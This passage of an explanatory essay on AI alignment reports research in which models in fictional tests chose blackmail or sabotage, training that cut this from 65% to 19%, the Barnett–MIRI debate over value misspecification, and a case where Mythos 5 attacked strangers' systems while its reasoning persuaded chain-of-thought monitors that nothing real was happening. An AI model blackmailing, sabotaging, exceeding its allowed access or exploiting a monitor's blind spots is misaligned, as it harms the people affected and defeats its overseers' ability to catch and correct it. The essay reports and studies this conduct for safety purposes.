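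Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice itself, in several drafts. In the last step, it rewrote each answer to agree with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved in 19% of cases. So the model that chose blackmail or sabotage in some stories could explain to somebody else why they shouldn't do such things when it had the principles in front of it. This is good evidence that its main problem was not ignorance, and that developers can sometimes use a model's knowledge to improve its conduct with fairly few resources.

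Earlier training consisted mostly of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think a model placed in a dramatic story and given tools may therefore have fallen back on how AIs behave in science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training on other tasks.

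These results are encouraging, but they come from fictional tests on older models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. They also say that Anthropic had already been using such methods in its released models, and Mythos 5 attacked strangers' systems two months after they published. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on advice about dilemmas carried over to one unfamiliar kind of situation, but apparently not to a long hacking exercise.

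### Did the early warnings exaggerate the problem?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, started a long argument about this in October 2023 with a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI had seen a large part of the problem as writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people would. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do this about as well as an ordinary person when given a description of an outcome. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should have become more optimistic.

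The Outcome Pump shows why this might matter. If the man with the trapped mother could have connected the device to a language model, the device could have used the model to check whether he would be happy with each outcome, and the explosion would have failed that check.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its picture of the world. An AI has to represent human values before it can prefer them, but representing them isn't enough. Bensinger similarly complained that people kept supposing MIRI's case had depended on AIs being bad at understanding language. His 2013 essay had said almost the opposite, since its genie understands its master perfectly.

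They are right about what they had written on superintelligence. But Barnett had said in his post that he wasn't accusing MIRI of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and that he didn't think alignment was solved. His point was about what human developers would have available. Bensinger had expected a machine's understanding to come too late to help them, but developers now have a usable account of ordinary human values while their models are still weak enough to correct. "The genie knows, but doesn't care" doesn't address that change.

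*Teaching Claude Why* supports Barnett more directly than anything available in 2023. It used a model's judgement of what is right to produce training material, and the material changed how the model behaved. If people had been unable to get such judgements from a machine, they would have had to write millions of words of advice themselves.

The same research shows that the account can be wrong. Choosing examples with the scoring model that Anthropic used in ordinary training worked even worse than the team's first attempt. The team thinks this model's scores poorly reflected how an AI should behave in these situations. Even a perfect copy of ordinary judgement would capture only what people approve of today, which may differ from what they would endorse after long reflection.

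Small faults matter more when a capable machine is searching for them. Suppose a language model judges plans and approves one in every 1,000 harmful ones by mistake. If careless people show it 20 harmful plans, the chance that it approves any of them is only about 2%. A machine that tries 100,000 harmful plans will get about 100 approved and can choose whichever suits it best. The Outcome Pump would similarly search every possible outcome for one that the judge approves.

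Mythos 5 got past a judge of this kind, apparently without trying to. Anthropic tested monitors that use a language model to read another model's chain of thought afterwards and report reckless behaviour. They would have missed the incident with the malicious software, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded them that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Their mistake was about the facts, so a better understanding of right and wrong would not have corrected it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests. Separate copies of Mythos 5 had also judged most of the evidence correctly when they saw it without the working copy's account of what was happening.
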